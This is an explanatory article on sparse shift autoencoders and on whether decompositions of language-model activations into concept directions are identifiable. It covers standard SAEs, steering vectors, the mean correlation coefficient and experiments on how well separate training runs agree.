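# Sparse shift autoencoders and the identifiable decomposition of language model activations

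## What is a sparse shift autoencoder, and what problem does it address?

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is a small neural network used to find the separate properties of a text, called concepts, that a language model represents internally. It learns from the differences between pairs of texts. For example, a language model turns the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" into two long lists of numbers, and subtracting the first list from the second gives a record of what changed. Here appeal, colour and finish changed, while shape and kind of object stayed the same. The SSAE learns to write such a difference as a sum of a few directions, ideally one per changed concept, without being told which concepts changed or what they are. The difference from one pair contains only the sum of the three changes, so separating them takes many pairs, with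 a different handful of concepts changing each time. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced the method in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* and proved that, under stated assumptions, it recovers the direction of each concept up to order and scale.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation (the SSAE literature often says "embedding"). An activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small model often used for experiments, and thousands in larger models. A single entry rarely means anything by itself, since it may increase for several unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space along which one concept varies. If language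 has a direction, moving the activation of an English sentence along it brings it closer to the activation of the French translation without changing the topic or sentiment.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that every concept works this way and that the contributions simply add up. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be a list with one entry for each concept in a text, let $g$ be the process that turns concepts into words, and let $f$ be the language model. The hypothesis then reads

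$$\mathbf{z} = f(g(\mathbf{c})) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{c} = c_1\mathbf{a}_1 + c_2\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation and each column $\mathbf{a}_k$ of the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ is the direction of concept $k$. Writing and reading may each be as complicated as they like; only the whole route from concepts to activation has to be linear. That is still a strong assumption, with evidence on both sides.

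If it holds, subtraction does something useful. For two texts with concepts $\mathbf{c}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{A}(\tilde{\mathbf{c}} - \mathbf{c}),$$

and every concept with the same value in both texts drops out. For the two frames, the columns for shape and object vanish and three columns remain, however many other things the model has registered about both phrases.

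There may well be more concepts than dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about law, cookery and football in several languages presumably represents far more properties than that. The extra directions must overlap with the others, which is called superposition. Abstracts on Joshi's page at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describe superposition as a projection from a larger concept space into a smaller activation space. Such a projection loses information. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with directions of equal length at 120 degrees to one another. The three directions sum to zero, so a text with concept values (1, 0, 0) has the same activation as one with (2, 1, 1). The activation alone can't distinguish the two, but if we assume that most concepts are absent from most texts, (1, 0, 0) is the better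 guess because only one concept is present.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

The standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) rests on that guess. An autoencoder is a network that reproduces its input after passing it through an intermediate code. In the classic application, compression, the code is shorter than the input. As *Position* (2025) explains in its primer, an SAE can have a code longer than its input, provided that only a few entries of the code differ from zero for any one input. An encoder computes the code $\mathbf{h}$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

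$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the network learns the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ is a latent. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_d$ is the direction that the corresponding latent contributes to the reconstruction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more columns than the activation has entries, and it usually has many more. For example, an SAE that the research group EleutherAI released for Pythia-70M has about 32,000 latents for the activation's 512 entries.

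Training minimises a loss with two parts, which *Latent Terms* (2026) writes in its common form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1.$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents. For language models, the training data are unlabeled activations of individual tokens. People work out afterwards what a latent stands for, typically by reading the texts that activate it.

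The main variants differ in how they keep the code sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for further sparsity, but the penalty also shrinks latents that should be large. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes values below it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

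Apart from its offset, the decoder output is a weighted sum of columns, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers hope that the columns of $\mathbf{W}_d$ will be the columns of $\mathbf{A}$, but the loss has no term for this. It rewards good reconstruction from few or small latents, whether or not those latents match concepts.

### Probes, steering vectors and mean differences

When someone already has a concept in mind, they can use more direct tools, such as a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. Training searches for a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $b$ such that $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z} + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is not. Under superposition, a probe may fail to detect the concept, because a boundary that is straight in the space of concepts may not stay straight after the projection.

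A steering vector changes a model's activations while it generates text. The user adds a multiple of the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{z}$, giving $\mathbf{z} + \lambda\mathbf{v}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change, and the model continues from the new value. With a good vector for gender, a sentence about a chief executive that would have continued with "he" continues with "she". Much of the interest in steering comes from alignment research, because it might, for example, make a model more truthful without further training.

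The usual recipe for a steering vector is the mean difference. Collect $N$ pairs of texts that differ only in concept $k$, such as "king" and "queen" or "groom" and "bride", and average the differences between their activations:

$$\mathbf{v}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^{(i)} - \mathbf{z}^{(i)}\right).$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each difference is a multiple of $\mathbf{a}_k$, and so is their average. If other concepts change as well, the average becomes a sum of all the directions involved, each weighted by its average change. A concept that moves one way in half the pairs and equally far the other way in the rest cancels out, so the recipe can work even when other concepts vary. But if a concept tends to change along with the target, some of it remains in the average. For example, if the ugly frame in each pair also tends to be the grey one,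 the vector for ugliness will contain some greyness, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not remove it.

Even concept vectors built with supervision can be improved. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to denoise vectors from linear probes and mean differences, which raised the rate of successful steering by 4–16% across six difficult concepts.

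### Between full supervision and none

Probes need labels, and mean differences need pairs of texts in which one known concept changes and, ideally, nothing else does. English vocabulary already supplies such pairs for gender. Pairs for truthfulness are much harder to produce, because someone has to write a few hundred false answers that each match a true one in length, tone, topic and confidence. Joshi and colleagues say this work holds back steering research. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) add in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that dependence on labels and contrasting prompts biases the search towards concepts that are predefined and easy to annotate. This second problem seems more serious, because more money would pay for more labels but not for labels of a property that nobody has thought of.

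An SAE avoids both problems because it needs no labels and no list of concepts, but one of its latents may represent several concepts at once. Suppose appeal and colour have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that pretty frames in the training data are nearly always pink. A pretty pink frame then contributes one unit of each. With separate latents for appeal and colour, the code is (1, 1) and its L1 penalty is 2. A single latent whose column has length 1 and points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is also its penalty. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the mixed latent. Anyone who later steers with that column to make a frame prettier will also make it pinker.

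The SSAE falls between these two. It needs pairs, but several concepts may change within a pair, and there is no need to know which ones or how many. The French word "taureau" (bull) and the English word "cow" make an acceptable pair, although they differ in both language and sex. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a comparison of interpretability methods, describes the set-up with two sets. The varying concepts, $V$, are all those that change somewhere in the dataset, and $S$ is the subset that changes in one particular pair. The method requires that $S$ is usually a small part of $V$ and that it differs from pair to pair. The workshop poster by Joshi and colleagues calls such pairs "far cheaper" than pairs that differ in one concept. This is plausible because in principle one can draw two texts at random from an existing dataset. But random texts tend to differ in many ways, and the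 more concepts change at once, the less sparse the difference becomes.

With this weak supervision, the SSAE offers identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine the latents, except for harmless differences such as their order and scale. The method doesn't name the latents, so a user still has to find out what each direction does, for instance by steering the model with each one in turn and reading what it writes.

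### The name and the history of the paper

"Shift" in the name means the change from one text in a pair to the other. The term is unrelated to shift-invariant sparse coding, a signal-processing method that *Shift-Invariant Sparse Coding for Audio Classification* (Grosse, Raina and colleagues, 2012) applied to speech and music. In that method, a shift is a displacement in time, and a recording is rebuilt from short patterns that can each start at any moment.

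The abbreviation SSAE also stands for the shrinking sparse autoencoder of *Toward a Robust Sparse Data Representation for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), the stacked sparse auto-encoder of *A new Sparse Auto-encoder based Framework using Grey Wolf Optimizer* (2022), the specialized sparse autoencoder of *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), the supervised sparse auto-encoder of *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), and the step-level sparse autoencoder of *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026). The step-level method is the easiest to confuse with the shift method because it too encodes new information, in this case what one step of a model's reasoning adds to the steps before it. It does this by giving the earlier steps to the encoder and decoder as context, rather than subtracting one activation from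 another.

Shruti Joshi, Andrea Dittadi, Sébastien Lachapelle and Dhanya Sridhar posted the SSAE paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025 as *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. A poster with the same title followed in July 2025 at the Actionable Interpretability workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The full paper appeared at ICML 2026 under a new title that names the autoencoder, and its claims are more careful. The workshop abstract claims accurate steering of single concepts "without the need for supervision", whereas the full paper refers to a weak form of supervision and adds the condition that a pair may differ in several concepts but not in all of them. The models also changed, from Llama-3.1 in the workshop abstract to mainly Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M in the full paper.

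## When is a decomposition of activations identifiable, and how is that measured?

A decomposition is identifiable if it is the only one possible, apart from harmless differences. The idea comes from classical statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. Neural networks can't meet that standard literally, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers therefore ask whether the data determine the representation, meaning the code that a trained model gives to each input. They usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so if identifiability fails even then, a larger dataset won't restore it.

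The linear representation hypothesis is not enough to make a decomposition identifiable. Take any invertible matrix $\mathbf{R}$ and insert it, with its inverse, between the directions and the concepts:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{A}\mathbf{R}^{-1})(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{c}).$$

An autoencoder with the true directions $\mathbf{A}$ and the true concept values $\mathbf{c}$ reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does one with dictionary $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{R}^{-1}$ and code $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{c}$. Because this holds for each text separately, adding more texts cannot distinguish the two.

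### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose that a text has two concepts, language (0 for English, 1 for French) and sentiment (0 for neutral, 1 for positive), and that their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation is then simply the list of concept values. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

$$\mathbf{R} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{A}\mathbf{R}^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

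The columns of the second matrix are the learned directions, (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). A neutral French text has the concept values (1, 0) and the code (0.71, 0.71). The decoder adds 0.71 of each direction, so the sentiment parts cancel, the language parts add up to 1, and the result is (1, 0) again.

Steering with either learned direction changes both language and sentiment. For example, adding the direction (0.71, −0.71) to a positive English text at (0, 1) moves it to (0.71, 0.29), which is more French and less positive. Adding (0.71, 0.71) instead moves it to (0.71, 1.71), which is more French and more positive. A user could change only the language by adding 0.71 of each direction, but could not work out those weights from the activations.

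### Two grades of identifiability

$\mathbf{R}$ is harmless if it only reorders the concepts and multiplies each by a nonzero number. The learned dictionary then has the same columns as $\mathbf{A}$, reordered and rescaled. If the number is negative, a direction that should lead towards French leads towards English, and the user subtracts it instead of adding it. Theory cannot determine the sign. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, compare it to choosing whether to measure an object's horizontal position from the left or from the right.

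A method that leaves only these differences open is identifiable up to permutation and scaling. A method that determines the latents only up to an invertible matrix is identifiable up to a linear map, or linearly identifiable. *From Isolation to Entanglement* calls these two grades strong and weak identifiability and allows a constant offset in both. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate the grades with an electric circuit that has a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. A code that contains twice the temperature, minus the resistance, half the current and three times the voltage is identified up to permutation and scaling. If every latent is a different weighted sum of all four quantities, the code is only linearly identified. A code in which each latent is a nonlinear but invertible function of one quantity, such as the cube of the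 resistance, falls between the two.

Linear identifiability is enough for detecting a concept. A probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on the true concepts has an exact equivalent on the mixed code, because

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{R}^{-1})(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{c}).$$

In the example, a probe for French is equally accurate before and after the rotation, so high probe accuracy on a code is not evidence that individual latents match individual concepts.

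For steering, linear identifiability falls short, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Let $\mathbf{A}_V$ contain the directions of the varying concepts, and suppose that the learned decoder is $\mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{L}$ for some unknown invertible matrix $\mathbf{L}$. Column $k$ of this decoder is

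$$\mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{L}\mathbf{e}_k = \sum_{j} L_{jk}\,\mathbf{a}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Adding the column to an activation changes concept $j$ by $L_{jk}$, for every $j$ at once. A steering vector for one concept needs a column of $\mathbf{L}$ with a single non-zero entry, and an arbitrary invertible matrix has no such column. In the rotation example $\mathbf{L}$ is $\mathbf{R}^{-1}$, and all four of its entries are 0.71 or −0.71.

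The user could undo the mixing by learning $\mathbf{L}^{-1}$, but this requires, for every concept, pairs of texts known to differ only in that concept. Such pairs are hard to collect, which is also why mean differences are hard to use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that learning a linear map may take fewer of these pairs than learning a steering function from scratch.

### Recovering the concepts and agreeing between runs

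Nobody knows the true concepts of a language model, so researchers often compare two training runs with each other instead of comparing a learned code with the true concepts. Nelson and colleagues define a kind of identifiability for each comparison. A method has structural identifiability if every optimal solution matches some true component of the process that generated the data. It has statistical identifiability if any two optimal solutions match each other. Both definitions allow a small error $\epsilon$ and a chosen set of differences, such as order and sign.

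Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the statistical definition to SAEs. Let two runs produce encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{D}'$. The runs agree if a single reordering of the latents with possible sign changes, $\boldsymbol{\Pi}$, satisfies

$$\|f(\mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol{\Pi} f'(\mathbf{z})\| \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{D}'\boldsymbol{\Pi}^\top\| \le \epsilon_D$$

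for practically all activations $\mathbf{z}$. They check the codes as well as the dictionaries because two runs can learn the same directions and still use them differently. With the three directions at 120 degrees from the superposition example, each of length 1, one encoder can write the same activation as (1, 0, 0) and another as (0, −1, −1).

Two runs must agree closely if both recover the true concept values accurately. If each of two codes, suitably reordered, lies within $\epsilon$ of the true values, they lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Two runs that differ by more than $2\epsilon$, however they are reordered, can't both be that accurate. Agreement is a useful test because it needs no labels and works on real data.

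But runs can agree without having found the concepts, since a procedure can return the same wrong answer every time. Principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance one after another, can do this. Suppose that in the example above French texts are slightly more often positive than English ones, and that the two concepts vary equally. The direction of greatest variance is then exactly the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and the next one is perpendicular to it. Every run therefore returns the same 45-degree mixture of the two concepts. The L1 penalty can also lead to the same wrong answer on every run when it is lower for one "pretty and pink" latent than for two separate ones.

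How closely two language models match depends on the grade of identifiability used to compare them. Roeder and colleagues had earlier proved that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, two models that predict the next token have the same activations just before the output, up to an unknown linear map. Nelson and colleagues tested this on two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M. They aligned the copies' activations and measured the remaining distance between them as a fraction of the activations' spread. This error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. The copies match better when more kinds of difference are ignored, although some of the improvement is automatic because a linear map has more freedom to fit.

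Structural identifiability also assumes a list of true concepts, which isn't always available even in principle. In the circuit in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance. The four quantities therefore have only two degrees of freedom, and a code with just temperature and current would lose no information. Whether that code has recovered "the" concepts depends on the level of description. The same problem arises with text, where a text's language could count as one concept, or each language could count as its own.

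### Which assumptions can help

The rotation is a simple case of a general difficulty with unsupervised learning. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that nonlinear independent component analysis, the task of recovering independent sources from an unknown and possibly curved mixture, always has solutions, but that they are far from unique. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a related result for disentanglement, the search for codes in which each latent represents one factor of variation. They showed that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about the model and the data.

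A construction with Gaussian variables shows why. If two independent concepts are Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the rotation cannot be detected from the data. If the concepts are not Gaussian, one can transform each into a Gaussian with the same variance, rotate the pair, and then invert the transformations. The resulting variables have the same joint distribution as the original concepts, but each mixes both concepts.

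The stretching is nonlinear, however, so it is ruled out when the map from concepts to activations has to be linear. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this restriction. For example, two independent concepts spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, it stands on a corner and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. Searching for independent coordinates therefore recovers the original axes, up to order, sign and scale.

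Nelson and colleagues tried this on four image datasets by applying ICA to the codes of ordinary autoencoders. A score for how far each latent encodes only one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. ICA changes a code only linearly, so much of what looked like poor learning was factors that had been learned but were linearly mixed. This improvement doesn't carry over easily to language, because such benchmarks usually vary their factors independently, while the factors in text are correlated. Assuming independence also doesn't help when the reason for separating two concepts is that they tend to occur together.

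Sparsity is another way to choose between codes. In the language example, a text that is French or positive but not both has one active latent in the true code and two in the rotated code. A text that is both has two in the true code and one in the rotated code, which is (0, 1.41). The true code is therefore sparser on average if texts with exactly one of the concepts outnumber texts with both. A proof based on sparsity thus needs an assumption about how often concepts occur apart. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello assume, among other things, that no two directions always occur together.

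Older work on dictionary learning instead restricts the dictionary. One common condition is low coherence, which means that no two columns point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. A stronger one is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every code $\mathbf{h}$ with at most a given number of active latents,

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{h}\|^2 \le \|\mathbf{D}\mathbf{h}\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{h}\|^2,$$

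so that any small group of columns is almost perpendicular. To see why this makes codes unique, suppose that two codes with $k$ active latents each give the same activation. Their difference has at most $2k$ active latents, and $\mathbf{D}$ maps it to zero. If the property holds for $2k$ latents with $\delta$ below 1, the left-hand inequality forces the difference to be zero, and the codes are the same. The three directions at 120 degrees pass this test for codes with one active latent, because $\delta$ is 0.5 for any two of them. All three together give $\delta = 1$, which is why (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) could coincide.

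Checking the condition is infeasible for a large dictionary, since 4,096 columns and 40 active latents give more than $10^{96}$ groups to examine. Joshi and colleagues object to the condition itself, arguing that concepts in language models, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, are intrinsically correlated. But coherence depends on the angle between two directions, and two concepts could always occur together and still have perpendicular directions. The objection holds only if language models represent concepts that occur together with similar directions, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

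Paired data supply information that single activations lack. If only the language changes between two texts, the difference between their activations is a multiple of (1, 0), and none of the rotated directions can explain the change alone. When several concepts change at once, a single pair isn't enough to identify the directions, so the SSAE combines pairs with sparsity.

### The mean correlation coefficient

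To check how far a learned code matches the concepts, researchers most often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In a review of 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, *Who Guards the Guardians?* counts 25 that rely on it. For $d$ concepts and $d$ latents,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}(c_i, h_{\pi(i)})\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways to assign each concept a latent of its own. Suppose that the absolute correlations are these:

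| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Matching language with latent 1 and sentiment with latent 2 gives an average of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. The other matching gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is the MCC. The formula suits identifiability up to permutation and scaling because the matching removes the effect of the latents' order, the absolute value removes the effect of their sign, and correlation doesn't depend on their scale.

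The MCC can be well above zero even when a code mixes two concepts completely. If language and sentiment are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each latent of the rotated code, so the MCC is 0.71. It helps to also report $R^2$, the share of a concept's variance that a linear regression on all latents explains. For the rotated code, $R^2$ is 1. A perfect $R^2$ with a mediocre MCC indicates that the code contains the concepts but mixes them.

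Correlation between concepts also distorts the score, and can raise or lower it. Under the formula in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, a code with latents $c_1 + 0.5c_2$ and $0.5c_1 + c_2$ has an MCC of 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the mixture is the same. For the 45-degree rotation, where one latent is a sum and the other a difference, the same correlation lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60.

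The MCC can also be high when concepts are missing. When there are fewer latents than concepts, the usual calculation averages only over matched pairs, so a single latent that reproduces one of ten concepts gets the maximum score of 1. But the MCC is lower when a code spreads each concept over several latents, even if those latents together determine the concept exactly. In one simulation, the MCC of such codes fell from about 0.85 with two latents per concept to about 0.65 with ten.

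Pure noise can score high when the sample is small. Over $n$ texts, the correlation between a concept and an unrelated latent is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the matching then picks the largest of $m$ such values, which is about $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$. With as many latents as concepts and only two texts per latent, random codes scored 0.83. *Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends at least ten texts per latent. The formula suggests a somewhat different rule, because the chance level depends much more on the number of texts than on $m$, which enters only through its logarithm. With 512 latents, the chance level is roughly 0.35 for 100 texts and 0.11 for 1,000. The formula is a rough lower estimate, so it is safer to also score a random code of the same size and report both scores.

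Papers differ in how they compute the MCC. *From Isolation to Entanglement* takes the best latent for each concept and lets two concepts share one. If latent 2 had correlations of 0.9 with language and 0.8 with sentiment, and latent 1 had 0.2 and 0.1, this method would give 0.85 and one-to-one matching 0.5. However, the paper chooses the latents on training data and scores them on separate sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated, which removes much of the luck and the distortion from correlated concepts. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, and neither method tests the effect of steering with a latent.

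When no labels exist, the MCC can compare a run's latents with those of another training run instead of with the concepts, and it then measures statistical identifiability. Joshi and colleagues use this to choose training settings. They train five runs per setting, compute the MCC for all ten pairs and take the median. A high value means that the runs agree, with the limits already described. For example, two runs that both return the 45-degree code have an MCC of 1 with each other and 0.71 with the labels.

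## Are standard sparse autoencoders identifiable?

Standard SAEs are identifiable under some conditions, but trained SAEs only partly meet them. Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually learn many of the same directions, especially for latents that are often active, but differ on the rest. Part of the problem is that the dictionary may allow several equally sparse codes for one activation. The encoder is also too simple to find the best code every time.

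### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this criterion, and the share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

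Comparing more runs helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of one run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored that explanation 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

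*Position* reports much better agreement. The average similarity between matched decoder directions in its TopK SAEs was 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536. These figures conflict less with the 42% than they seem to, because they measure average similarity rather than the share of latents that match. If 70 out of 100 pairs were identical and the other 30 had a similarity of 0.4, the average would be 0.82, but 30 latents would fail the 0.7 test.

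The training and the matching differed too. *Position* tried six values of $K$, the number of active latents, and kept the one with the best agreement. It compared only decoder directions, and its dictionary for Pythia-160M was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. They had found that overlap falls as the dictionary or $K$ grows. They had also found that it rises with longer training, which should have favoured their SAEs, since *Position* trained on only 500 million tokens.

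The two papers do contradict each other on which SAEs agree more between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In *Position*, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B, well below TopK. Many latents of the Pythia ReLU SAEs were almost never active, so they got little training that could align them. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each training recipe keeps latents active.

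A larger experiment helps reconcile the results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent of one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a match, meaning a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. Latents had matches in about 75% of the other runs on average, but few were near that average. Many had matches in nearly every run, and a smaller group had matches in almost none.

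Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more to surface features of the text. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

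The unstable latents were not simply noise, because their directions together covered much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space in every run. Different runs seem to find the same region but divide it along different axes, as in the 45-degree rotation of language and sentiment. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in synthetic data with known directions, where the SAEs recovered the region but not the individual directions. Some of Paulo and Belrose's orphans may therefore be alternative descriptions of something that both runs found.

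### When is a sparse code unique?

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary doesn't guarantee reproducible codes. Classical work on sparse coding asks when an activation has only one sparse code for a given dictionary. The simplest condition uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i^\top\mathbf{d}_j|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}.$$

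If a code has $k$ active latents and $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, no other code with $k$ or fewer active latents gives the same activation. If the columns are perpendicular, $\mu$ is 0 and the condition places no limit on $k$.

The guarantee breaks down when columns are nearly parallel. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for positive sentiment and (0.995, 0.0995) for polite French, which has a small positive-sentiment component. The coherence is 0.995, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. A positive French text with activation (1, 1) can be coded as either "French 1, positive 1" or "polite French 1.005, positive 0.9". Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two active latents, but a reader would describe the text differently depending on which code they saw.

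A real SAE never reconstructs its input exactly, which makes the identifiability problem worse. "French" and "polite French" are only 0.1 apart, so if errors of that size are acceptable, the SAE can swap one for the other without adjusting anything else.

The coherence condition is too strict for large dictionaries. When 16,384 columns share 768 dimensions, as in *Position*'s SAEs for Pythia-160M, some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.035, however the columns are arranged. The guarantee then covers at most 14 active latents, but the SAE uses 20. The restricted isometry property is less demanding because it depends on groups of columns rather than the most similar pair. Random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k\ln(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of columns and $k$ is the number of active latents. For 40 active latents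 out of 4,096, this expression is about 185, so 768 dimensions may well be enough, depending on the constant.

Superposition alone therefore doesn't rule out unique codes. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with typical similarities of about one over the square root of the dimension (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026). Codes may not be unique when concepts have directions much closer together than random ones. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this high coherence probably unavoidable in language models, because the models' features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated.

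Correlated concepts cause a second problem even when their directions are perpendicular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the two always have the same strength, training favours a single latent for both, as with the pretty pink frames. If their strengths vary independently, the activations spread over a plane, and other pairs of axes in that plane may also describe them with two latents. The SSAE can separate such concepts if one changes without the other in its pairs of texts.

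### The amortisation gap

Suppose now that the dictionary is known and every activation has a unique sparse code. Someone still has to find that code. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, which is accurate but slow. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every activation, which statisticians call amortised inference because the cost of learning is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the average loss that this shortcut adds:

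$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\left[\ell(\mathbf{z}, f(\mathbf{z})) - \min_{\mathbf{h}}\ell(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{h})\right].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and $\ell$ measures how good a code is for the fixed dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

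O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual one-layer encoder always has an amortisation gap if it must handle every sparse code with two or more active latents. This holds even where the restricted isometry property makes the codes recoverable in principle.

The three directions at 120 degrees show what goes wrong. In this example, codes have no negative values, and the encoder computes each latent by taking the inner product of the activation with that latent's direction and applying ReLU. For the code (1, 0, 0), the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU returns the correct code. For (1, 1, 0), the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right latents active but at half their true values. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but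 turn the first one into (2, 0, 0).
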